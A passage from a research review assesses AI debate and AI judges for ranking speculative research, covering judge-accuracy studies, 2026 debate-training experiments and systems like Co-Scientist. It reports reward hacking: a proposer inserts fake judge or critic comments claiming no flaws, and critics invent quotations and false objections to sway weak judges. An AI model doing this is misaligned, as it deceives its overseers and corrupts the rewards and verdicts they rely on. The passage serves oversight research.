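| Michael and colleagues, human judges | Verified quotations | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | Verified quotations | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, human judges | Reference sources | 61–63% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
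| Carro and colleagues, human judges | No private text | 41–51% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Among the human judges, accuracy after debate falls as the evidence gets harder to check. But the experiments also differ in their questions, their debaters and what the judges believed beforehand, so the table can't show that the difficulty of checking caused the drop. The test that removed the quotations and kept the same kind of question is better evidence, though it used only AI judges.

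### Evidence and the look of evidence

Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges sometimes believed quotations that the program had marked as unverified, despite the instruction not to trust them. Quotation marks could therefore sway a judge even without proof behind them. The judges also favored longer arguments even when these were worse, so the researchers capped the length. Weaker debaters were more likely to make up quotations, which the program exposed in the QuALITY experiments. In a dispute about research, however, a proposer can cite a pilot result that nobody can look up before the verdict. Khan and colleagues expect debate to work poorly without verified evidence, because a dishonest debater could invent a whole alternative story.

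Giving the judge time to check claims is only a partial remedy. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read answers from an AI model they knew was usually right, then researched those answers online. Afterward, they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants arguments for both possible answers before letting them question the model. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

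*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of presentation. In the study, 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories, with each debater accusing a different suspect. Both debaters had the same facts and were told not to invent any. In most of the debates, the researchers changed how one side presented its case but not the evidence in the story. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers used only changes that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the 8.6 points is the effect of presentation selected to work, but a debater that learns to win would also select presentation this way.

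The study is weaker evidence than it first appears for telling judges to ignore rhetoric and stick to hard evidence. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the others. But Liu and colleagues point out that nearly all of the physical-evidence explanations came from the two stories, out of four, that judges found easiest. In one, about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did worse than the rest (63% against 76%). In the other, about a stolen necklace, they did far better (85% against 25%). That story had a useful physical clue, heel marks in a carpet, while many of the other judges focused on a colonel whose suit had large pockets.

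Relying on physical evidence worked in the story where that evidence was good, but it didn't keep judges from being swayed by presentation. In the altered debates, judges who relied on physical evidence chose the altered side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who gave explanations.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in the two easier stories and second in the two harder ones, so story difficulty alone may explain the difference. If speaking first does help, it would offset some of the extra burden that Bailenson and Rips found on whoever opens a dispute.

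Overall, the judges identified the culprit only about half of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers made the task hard on purpose by pairing the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers most suspected. Still, this is a bad result for debates in which both sides stuck to true facts. These debates also resemble a dispute over S more closely than the QuALITY debates do, since two researchers may accept the same results and disagree about what they imply.

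### Questions that already have answers

To score a judge, an experimenter needs to know the right answer, so every question in these experiments had a known answer, and none tested speculative claims that could not yet be checked. Even a question that Carro and colleagues wrote about quantum computers in 2030 asks what the consulting firm McKinsey has estimated, which anyone can look up.

Khan and colleagues also gave both debaters the same access to evidence, which the advocates of N and S usually don't have. They took quotations away from both sides, which shows how much quotations help the judge but not whether they give an unfair advantage to the side that has them. To find out whether judges give too much weight to checkable evidence, an experimenter could let only one debater use verified quotations and sometimes assign that debater the wrong answer.

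Even if the accuracy figures carried over to long shots, a funder would have to use them carefully. Suppose S has a 5% chance of being sound before two debaters argue over it, and the judge rules against it. Suppose also that the judge is equally accurate whether S is sound or not.

| Judge's accuracy | Chance that S is sound after a verdict against it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 88%, as with verified quotations | 0.7% | N |
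| 70.1%, as with reference sources | 2.2% | N |
| 57.6%, as with no private text | 3.7% | S |

A verdict against S should change the funder's choice only if the judge's accuracy is above about 61%. With a judge like those in the main debate condition of Carro and colleagues, the funder should fund S even if it loses the debate. Nobody knows how accurate judges are on real long shots, because measuring that would mean funding many of the directions they rejected and waiting years to see which succeeded.

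## One side proposes, the other criticizes: the mathematics experiments of 2026

In the story debates, both sides had an answer to defend, whereas in a dispute over S the proposer has to build a case and the critic only has to find fault with it. In 2026 several teams tested debates of this kind, in which one model solves a problem, another attacks the solution, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. The problems came from mathematics, programming and logic, so the researchers knew the true answers and could tell when a critic had won with a bad objection.

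### Training a proposer and a critic together

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for high school students. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts are the training reward. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers left unchanged. The judge solved about 67% of the problems on its own.

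A single model learned both roles. It could reason privately at any length, but the judge saw only the final solution and the final objection. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. If the proposer won six votes, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer with a judge but no critic, and another whose reward came from the true answers. With no critic, the judge's approval kept rising, while accuracy rose briefly and then fell. This is called reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. The proposer learned to add comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. One wrong solution included a comment from an imaginary critic saying it couldn't find any flaws. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions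 had such comments. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points).

The two-point gain is small and comes from only four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they warn that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They care more that accuracy didn't fall after the peak, because when nobody knows the true answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then.

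### A critic that wins against almost everything

These figures all come from debates in which the critic had a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and eventually won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a shorter post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

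The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess, which restored the balance. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language. It occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy held up.

The judge's employer learns almost nothing from a critic's victories if the critic beats almost everything. Suppose it beats 99% of wrong solutions and 98% of correct ones. If S had a 5% chance of being sound beforehand, that chance should fall only to 4.95% if S loses the debate. If S wins, which would almost never happen, the chance should rise to about 9.5%. A funder who knows the critic's record would ignore the loss, but one who doesn't would probably drop S.

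The critic had another advantage besides length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that it reads the solution before it writes, so it can fit its objection to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection. They don't see this as entirely bad, because after training they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They accept a critic that argues its case regardless of the truth, like a defense attorney, and even lies, as long as the proposer learns to write correct solutions. A funder acts on the verdict itself, so it can't accept such a critic as easily.

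Asking critics to be honest made no lasting difference. Some were instructed to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that change the answer, and others to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, both groups behaved the same way. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did. They had learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

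The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Letting the proposer reply undid much of the harm, bringing accuracy close to what the ordinary judge achieved without a reply. A reply didn't help the ordinary judge. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a reply matters most when the judge can't work out the answer alone, as with S.

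Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent project that used a similar setup with different models and easier mathematics problems. Its critic also learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the exploitation got worse during training even as the proposer's solutions improved. So a debate can train a good proposer while its verdicts become less reliable. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a critic trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

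### Judges who accept too much

In other experiments, the judge's main fault was being too easy on the proposer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. They used four formats, with and without a critic, and did not train the models. The critic was free to agree with the proposer. In 14 of the 20 combinations of model pair and format, accepting wrong answers accounted for at least 70% of the judge's errors.

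Adding a critic reduced these errors without causing many new ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro defended puzzle answers without a critic, Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, wrongly accepted an answer in 18.3% of cases and wrongly rejected one in 0.8%. With a critic, these rates fell to 8.3% and zero.

Debate helped three of the five pairs and made no measurable difference to the other two. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help:

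1. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
2. The judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check, and not as testimony to summarize.

One programming problem was to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The critic argued that the program accepted totals that no tree could have. The judge tried its own small case, three nodes with a total of 3, found that the program's tree had a total of 5, and rejected the program. In another problem, judged by gpt-oss-20B, the program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero. The critic named that exact input, but the judge relied on a nonexistent line of code that handled it and ruled for the proposer with 99% confidence. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was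 one.

Both conditions failed together in the two pairs that did not benefit, so the study can't show which matters more. In a follow-up that added mathematics, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate helped five of eight pairings, but they now suspect that judges mostly accept the critic's verdict without checking it. For one judge, recall (the share of cases it should have caught that it caught) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions probably explain part of that drop, since those are the ones critics get wrong.

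The judges' instructions for the programming problems also put the burden of proof mostly on the critic. To reject a program, the judge needed a specific input on which the program failed. To accept one, the judge had to work through at least one nontrivial example successfully. For two pairs of models, Elasky and colleagues removed this rule along with some related instructions, such as a warning to distrust the proposer's defense of its own code. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one judge's score after a debate hardly moved (from 0.833 to 0.847), while the other's fell from 0.787 to 0.732. Part of the fall may be due to formatting, because the second judge also produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read.

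Debate therefore does not inherently favor the critic. The critics that overwhelmed their judge had trained only to win, while those in the programming and puzzle experiments had not trained and could agree with the proposer. The tasks and models also differed, so comparing the two studies proves little by itself. Better evidence comes from within the Google DeepMind experiments, where the same kind of critic conceded often or rarely depending on how long it had trained, and a word limit determined whether it won almost every time.

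The choice of judge matters even without a critic. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that various judges would accept. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to end up less badly fooled (a correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings). Size did not reliably predict how badly judges from different model families were fooled. Judges of about the same size from three families scored from 0.37 to 0.85 on a scale where 0 means no worse than at the start and 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. Even the best judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

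### An objection that is true of every early long shot

The ordinary judge in the Google DeepMind experiments could resist a bad objection because it could do the mathematics. One problem asked for every x that makes log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. The proposer correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic objected that the solution mishandled the case in which the first term is zero, and that it failed to prove there were no other answers. The judge went back through the algebra. With y standing for log₂ x, the condition becomes

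y² − 4y − 12 = 0,

which has only two roots, 6 and −2, and these give 64 and 1/4. If the first term is zero, the sequence is 0, 1, 2/3, which isn't geometric. The judge ruled for the proposer.

A critic who says that S has no evidence behind it also accuses the proposer of failing to prove something, but this time the accusation is true. It is true of nearly every long shot at an early stage, including the ones that later succeed, so a judge who checks it carefully will only confirm it. Showing that the final answer is wrong settles a contest problem, but in the worked example, the absence of early results should lower S's probability only from 5% to 4.6%. The judge has to decide how much a true criticism matters, which the mathematics experiments hardly tested.

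Critics also seem to invent objections less often when the judge can check them. Elasky and colleagues ran debates in which critics wrongly objected to correct answers in 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzle cases and 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming cases. They attribute the difference to how easily a false objection can pass for a true one. A judge can test a made-up rule against several example grids, but a made-up account of what a program does looks plausible to a judge that can't run the program. A critic of S, by contrast, can object without making anything up.

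Word limits wouldn't restrain this critic either. The objection "S has produced no results in three years" takes eight words, but the proposer needs more to explain what a sound S would have shown by now and why that is so little. Kenton and colleagues admit that their word limits may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. In a dispute over research, the same limits could hurt the proposer more.

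Training could make the problem worse. In mathematics, a proposer can beat the critic by giving a correct solution, but a model trained to propose research could instead learn to propose N, like debaters whose judge gives unchecked arguments little weight. This is a guess, since none of these teams trained models on research proposals. Brown-Cohen and Kenton count open-ended research among the tasks that most need a judge's opinion, but they tested only contest mathematics. Elasky and colleagues don't know whether their results will apply to designing experiments or steering research.

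Elasky and colleagues advise developers to reward critics for objections that the judge can test and for stating which premise would change the verdict. This advice would help if it did carry over. A critic of S would then have to name a result that a sound S should probably have produced by now, instead of just saying "no results", and the proposer could dispute that claim.

The judge would still have to decide for whichever side was right, and that is difficult even in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the true answers, and it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change for the critic to learn from them.

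## AI systems that choose research ideas by debate

Several AI systems already use debate to choose among research ideas, where nobody knows the right choice in advance. Their published instructions favor ideas that a laboratory or a computer can test soon, often because the user wants such ideas. That could put a direction like S at a disadvantage, but none of these systems' evaluations compares long shots with near-term ideas of equal merit.

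### How Co-Scientist ranks ideas

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language. Several agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 models but with different instructions, then work on it in a loop:

1. A generation agent reads papers online and proposes hypotheses, sometimes after writing out an imaginary discussion among experts.
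2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. It looks for earlier work, splits the hypothesis into assumptions and checks them one at a time.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and updates their ratings. Top-ranked hypotheses meet in debates of several turns, and the others get a single quick comparison.
4. An evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the leaders. It may combine two of them, simplify one so that it is easier to test, or look for an unconventional alternative.
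5. A meta-review agent summarizes the criticisms that keep coming up, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The ratings follow the Elo system, which comes from chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1200. When hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A's rating then changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. With K at 32, a common choice in chess, the winner of an even match gains 16 points. A hypothesis rated 1200 that beats one rated 1400 gains 24, because it had an expected score of only 0.24.

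An Elo rating reflects how often an idea wins and doesn't measure how valuable the idea would be if it were true. Suppose the judge prefers ideas like N to ideas like S in 60% of debates, a modest preference equal to about 70 Elo points. But if ninety ideas like N compete against ten like S, and nothing else distinguishes them, the ten long shots will tend to end up at the bottom. In the pseudocode that Gottweis and colleagues published, the evolution agent works from the top five hypotheses, so the long shots probably wouldn't be developed further.

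Co-Scientist partly guards against this bias toward claims with near-term checkable evidence. The ranking agent is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, so a long shot may mostly compete with hypotheses like it. The evolution agent also sometimes has instructions to produce unconventional hypotheses, but these still have to win their debates.

### What the debates reward

By default, Gottweis and colleagues want hypotheses that fit the scientist's goal and are plausible, novel, testable and safe. A plausible hypothesis has no obvious flaws and justifies any conflict with established knowledge. A testable one can be checked within the scientist's constraints. The scientist can add other criteria, but the defaults don't include the size of the payoff. S would do well on novelty and badly on testability, and its main attraction, the 100 units, wouldn't count.

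The supplement includes the debate prompt. The model has to play a panel of experts who have no prior preference and must pick one of two hypotheses because only one can go ahead. The panel talks for three to five turns, or ten at most. It considers whether each hypothesis is likely to be correct, useful and practical, detailed enough, original, and desirable to implement. It also looks for weaknesses in both. Usefulness might cover some of the payoff, but the prompt doesn't have the panel weigh the payoff against the chance of success.

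This debate is looser than the ones in the earlier experiments. One model writes all the speeches and the verdict, and nobody on the panel is assigned to defend either hypothesis, although the pseudocode describes two scientists who each defend one. Nobody therefore has a reason to explain why a long-shot hypothesis would have no evidence yet even if it were sound.

Gottweis and colleagues print part of one such debate, about the cause of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the motor neurons. The first hypothesis is that a protein called TDP-43 gets stuck at the pores of the cell nucleus. The second is that a cellular stress response, usually seen as a reaction to damage, helps to trigger the disease. The first hypothesis wins after the experts ask what evidence supports the second. One expert calls the second "a high-risk, high-reward scenario" and, since they can choose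 only one, prefers "the more grounded approach". The same expert likes that the first hypothesis needs only standard experiments and that many of the antibodies are commercially available.

A funder who reasoned this way would choose N over S without asking what S might yield. But the example is weak evidence of a bias, because it is one abbreviated debate, chosen as an illustration, and the second idea may simply have been worse. In the version of the ALS goal in the supplement, the scientist had also asked for a feasible experiment, and the system had listed feasibility among the qualities to look for, so a judge that preferred the feasible idea would be following the request.

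The summaries of past criticism could matter more than any single verdict. In the sample for ALS, the meta-review agent recommends that future proposals "err on the side of testability" when it is unclear whether an idea is too simple or too complex. It also criticizes many ideas as only incrementally novel, so its feedback doesn't favor testability alone. Both comments go into the instructions for the next round. If the advice about testability has more influence, the system may stop proposing long shots, and the scientist who reads the final ranking won't know that they are missing.

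### What the tests could check

Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers, and found that higher-rated answers were right more often. The top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. They also found that the debate prompt was better than a plain request to choose the better idea at picking the correct answer when both candidates had high ratings. The debate prompt also nearly eliminated a tendency to favor whichever candidate came second.

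On open research questions, the system mostly graded its own hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues took 203 research goals, divided the hypotheses for each into ten equal groups from earliest to latest, and found that Elo ratings from the system's own debates rose from group to group. The ratings would rise if the ideas were getting better, but also if the system were only learning to make them look more testable.

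Outside experts gave a less striking result. They ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other AI models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on 11 of 15 difficult goals written by seven biomedical researchers. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but four ranks always average 2.5, so the other three models must have averaged about 2.55. The experts also gave Co-Scientist the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09 out of 5). Gottweis and colleagues say that reliable conclusions require larger studies.

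The laboratory tests are more impressive. The system looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of thirty top-ranked candidates to test on leukemia cells, and three (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited the cells. Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, worked. The success rate was lower for the drugs without prior evidence, as one would expect, but eight drugs are far too few to establish a difference.

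The drug KIRA6 also shows why scientists like ideas they can test quickly. The system predicted that KIRA6 would selectively stop the growth of a leukemia cell line called MOLM-13. In the laboratory, halving the growth of MOLM-13 took 1,750 nanomolar of the drug, nearly ten times the 180 nanomolar needed for non-leukemic control cells. A different leukemia line, KG-1a, needed only 10 nanomolar. The experiment quickly showed that the prediction was wrong about MOLM-13 and that KG-1a was a more promising target.

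Two further tests had the same advantage. In one, the system proposed three biological targets for liver fibrosis, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. In the other, it proposed how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and its top-ranked answer matched a discovery that researchers had already made but not yet published.

People also filtered the ideas for evidence. In a separate exercise, an oncologist removed weak drug proposals from the system's output, and one ground for removal was too little preclinical evidence that the drug would work. Nine blood and cancer specialists in two groups then rated 78 of the system's proposals. Their ratings were mostly favorable, and the two groups agreed well (a rank correlation of 0.745). The oncologist's screening would have removed proposals with little evidence even if the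 ranking agent had no preference for checkable evidence.

Gottweis and colleagues say that testing the system's hypotheses on a large scale is infeasible because experiments take so much time and money. They could validate only ideas that a laboratory could test quickly or compare with a finished result. These tests could not show whether Co-Scientist had put a brilliant fifteen-year project at the top of a list or wrongly put it at the bottom. The leukemia results are a reason to take its rankings of ideas like N seriously, but they are hardly relevant to S.

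### A judge that accepts almost nothing

A debate can also supply the reward for training a model to propose research ideas. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) took papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences and extracted the research question from each. A small model, Qwen 2.5 14B, proposed an answer to each question. A judge made up of several copies of a larger model compared the proposal with the paper's abstract. The reward was 1 if the core method matched and 0 otherwise.

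Early judges were easy to fool. In one case, the small model wrote the placeholder "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which had access to the abstract, filled in the missing idea, found that it matched the abstract, and gave the reward.

To find a stricter judge, Salimi and colleagues had seven experts label 177 proposals as matching or not matching. They tried judges with different combinations of roles: analysts who break the proposal and the abstract into parts and compare them, critics who attack the analysts' reasoning, a moderator who keeps the discussion on the method, and an evaluator who reads everything and decides. Precision is the share of accepted proposals that deserved acceptance, and recall is the share of deserving proposals that the judge accepted.

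| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no discussion | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Moderator, analyst and evaluator | 0.897 | 0.322 |
| Full set of four roles, plus a second analyst and a second critic | 0.924 | 0.200 |
| Three analysts and an evaluator | 0.962 | 0.372 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator (the chosen judge) | 1.00 | 0.300 |

With the extra analyst and critic, the judge turned down four in five deserving proposals. Salimi and colleagues suggest that too much criticism pushes the group toward rejection. The critic is a more likely cause than the extra analyst, since the group with three analysts and no critic had the highest recall in the table. But the chosen judge had no critic and still rejected 70% of the deserving proposals, so a debate can be very strict even when no one is assigned to criticize.

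The perfect precision is based on few cases. The published accuracy figures imply that about 56 of the 177 proposals deserved acceptance, so the chosen judge accepted only about 17 in each run. Even with all 17 acceptances correct, the true error rate could be more than 10%.

Salimi and colleagues rightly put precision first, because a model in training will exploit any bad idea that earns a reward, whereas a good idea that goes unrewarded does less harm. A funder of long shots has nearly the opposite problem. Suppose five of 100 proposals like S are sound, and the funder can replace each rejected proposal with a project like N.

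- With no judge at all, the funder backs all 100 and expects 500 units.
- The chosen judge would accept 1.5 of the five sound proposals on average and none of the others. That yields 150 units, and the 98.5 replacements add 315, for a total of 465.
- The single model without discussion would accept about 2.5 sound proposals and, at the error rate its figures imply, about 3.8 unsound ones. The total is about 545.

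The judge with perfect precision does worse than no judge, and the one that Salimi and colleagues discarded as too lenient does best. These error rates are not a reliable guide to real long shots, because the judges only had to compare a proposal with a known abstract. Still, the arithmetic shows that a funder learns little from a judge's precision if the judge achieves it by rejecting most of the good ideas.

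These results also don't show a bias against speculative ideas. A proposal counted as "deserving" if it matched a published paper, whether that paper was safe or speculative, so the judge could have been equally strict with both kinds. Salimi and colleagues would have had to measure recall separately for speculative and near-term ideas to find a bias, but the labels don't distinguish them.

Using published papers as the target may matter more than the debate. A proposal receives no reward if it is better than the published paper but different from it, or if it is too strange for any conference to have accepted. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favor proposals that resemble known work over ones that would change a field.

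Still, on 30 open questions from doctoral students, experts rated the trained model's ideas more novel than the untrained model's (3.43 against 2.83 out of 5) and slightly less feasible (3.13 against 3.29). The experts didn't know which system had written each idea. This is some evidence that strict debate doesn't have to train a model to propose cautious ideas. But part of the novelty gain probably came from selection, because the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it judged most novel.

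### A debate that has to end in something falsifiable

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a system whose debate format favors testable ideas. The system starts from a research topic, runs its own experiments and produces a finished paper. Three agents first debate what to investigate. An innovator proposes risky hypotheses that challenge conventional assumptions. A pragmatist asks whether the available hardware and time are enough to test them. A contrarian looks for weaknesses and for other explanations of the expected result. A fourth agent then condenses the discussion into two to four falsifiable hypotheses, each with criteria for testing it and a list of baselines for comparison.

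Unlike Co-Scientist's panel, this debate includes an innovator who argues for risky ideas, but an idea gets through only if it ends up as a hypothesis the system can test. S might well be falsifiable in principle, since after fifteen years everyone would know whether it had worked. The pragmatist would still object that no experiment within the budget could settle it. The innovator could offer a smaller hypothesis about the first step of S, which would be a good outcome if that step were informative. But a failed first experiment would provide almost no evidence about the rest of S.

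These rules are sensible for a system that has to produce a paper in one run. Liu, Qiu and colleagues removed the debates and reran the system on ten machine-learning topics, keeping the best of three attempts at each. Average paper quality fell from 5.62 to 4.25 on a ten-point scale, the largest drop from removing any single component. They attribute part of the difference to the pragmatist filtering out infeasible hypotheses. But the test also removed a second debate, in which an optimist, a skeptic and a methodologist discuss the results, so it can't show how much the first debate contributed.

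When an experiment fails, AutoResearchClaw can also repair it or return to the debate with the failure on record. Liu, Qiu and colleagues argue that this lets it try riskier hypotheses than a system that stops at the first error. The option value of being able to continue helps ideas whose first test takes few resources and yields a lot of information.

One of their case studies shows that evidence can pass a check and still not answer the research question. To prevent fabrication, the system traces the numbers in a paper back to the experiments that produced them. In a study of cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will perform on new data, it compared eight methods and got identical results for all of them because the experiment had gone wrong. The numbers still passed the check because the system had measured them. In another run, a person told the system to check whether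 the methods gave different results, and the resulting paper reported real differences.

### Can AI judges recognize a new idea?

Novelty is usually a long shot's best chance in such debates, so it matters whether AI judges can recognize it. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a benchmark of 1,381 machine-learning ideas that experts had scored from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and five of the six didn't correctly identify any of the ideas that experts had scored 1 or 5.

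The models' reasoning was much better than their scores. Their written justifications covered 61% to 80% of the points human experts had made. Schopf and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' score from the internal activity of smaller, open models at the end of their reasoning. The classifier outperformed the best alternative method by 22.3% on average and recognized some of the extreme scores, but it was still wrong more than half the time. The researchers conclude that the models contain information about novelty that their scores don't reflect.

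Middling scores can hurt a long shot when a judge adds up several criteria. Suppose the long shot, S, deserves 5 for novelty and 2 for feasibility, while N deserves 2 and 4. S should win 7 to 6. If the judge scores feasibility correctly but gives S a 4 and N a 3 for novelty, N wins 7 to 6. The disadvantage disappears if the judge also pulls the feasibility scores toward the middle, but Schopf and colleagues tested only novelty, so their results don't show whether judges do this. Co-Scientist's debates partly avoid the problem because the panel has to name a winner and can't call both ideas moderately novel.

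Other AI judges are too generous. Salimi and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 72B to score ideas from eight sources, nearly all of them AI systems or variants of their own. On one set of questions, its average novelty scores ran from 3.70 to 4.28. Human experts scored ideas from seven of the same sources on the 30 open questions, and their averages ran from 2.12 to 3.43. Because the questions differed, the gap isn't a clean measure of overrating. But the rankings also differed. Qwen gave ideas from two elaborate systems, GPT Researcher and ResearchAgent, higher novelty scores than those from the plain untrained model, while the human experts gave them lower ones.

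Some of this generosity comes from not knowing the literature. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist's reflection agent ideas from recent biology papers, which were therefore no longer new. The agent rated their novelty at an average of 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. Many systems may lack this safeguard. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working research systems and found that only 38% reported any method of verifying novelty, though they treat the figure as approximate because their two coders often disagreed on this point.

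If a judge overrates an old idea, a search can correct the error by finding the earlier paper, but no search can show what a new idea will be worth in fifteen years. Ding and colleagues find that AI discoveries are easiest to trust in fields where a computer can check the results, for example by verifying a formal proof or by running and scoring a program. If developers judge their systems by such successes, they will learn most about ideas that are easy to check.

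## Grant reviewers shown other reviewers' scores: two field experiments

Grant reviewers, like AI judges, assess untested research ideas. Experiments on these reviewers can measure how much criticism sways a judge compared with praise, which the evaluations of AI judges did not measure. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments in real grant competitions at an American medical school, where criticism swayed reviewers more than praise did.

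### What the reviewers saw

The first competition received 47 proposals, each up to three pages long, on health problems that computing might help with, and gave prizes of $500 or $1,000. The second received 50 proposals on the microbes that live in the human body and gave five awards of up to $50,000. In total, 369 reviewers made 761 assessments of the 97 proposals, and the competitions paid out more than $250,000.

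Reviewers worked online and didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it. Each gave an overall score, from 1 to 8 in the first competition and from 1 to 9 in the second, with higher scores being better. Reviewers then saw their score next to a range, such as 2–5, that the researchers had made up and presented as other reviewers' scores. They could then revise their own score. In the first competition, the range was always higher or lower than the reviewer's own score. In the second, it was 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, regardless of the reviewer's own score.

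Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.73 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.46. Reviewers who saw a range that included their own score hardly changed it (0.03 points). A small control group saw only their own scores again, and none of them changed their scores.

The experiments randomly assigned reviewers to see criticism or praise, even among those who had given a proposal the same middling score. The quality of the proposals therefore can't explain why reviewers who saw criticism changed their scores more. In ordinary grant review it could, because a proposal with bad scores is often bad, and a reviewer who lowers a score after seeing criticism may be right to do so.

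This comparison only works for middling scores, because a reviewer who had given the top score couldn't be shown a higher one. Among the 430 assessments with middling scores, the asymmetry is weaker. Compared with reviewers who saw a matching range, those who saw lower scores lowered their own by 0.63 points and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.56. The difference of 0.07 points is well within sampling error. It grows to 0.16 after adjusting for the original score, and to 0.40 after also comparing each reviewer's responses across several proposals, though the latter estimate uses only 305 assessments. The direction of the asymmetry is fairly consistent, but its size is less certain than the main result suggests.

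### What happens to a proposal that divides its reviewers

Suppose two proposals each have two reviewers and an average score of 5. The reviewers agree about one proposal and disagree about the other. Each reviewer then sees the other's score and changes their own by the average amount that Lane and colleagues measured.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed proposal, before | 5 | 5 | 5 |
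| Agreed proposal, after | 5.03 | 5.03 | 5.03 |
| Divided proposal, before | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Divided proposal, after | 5.27 | 4.46 | 4.87 |

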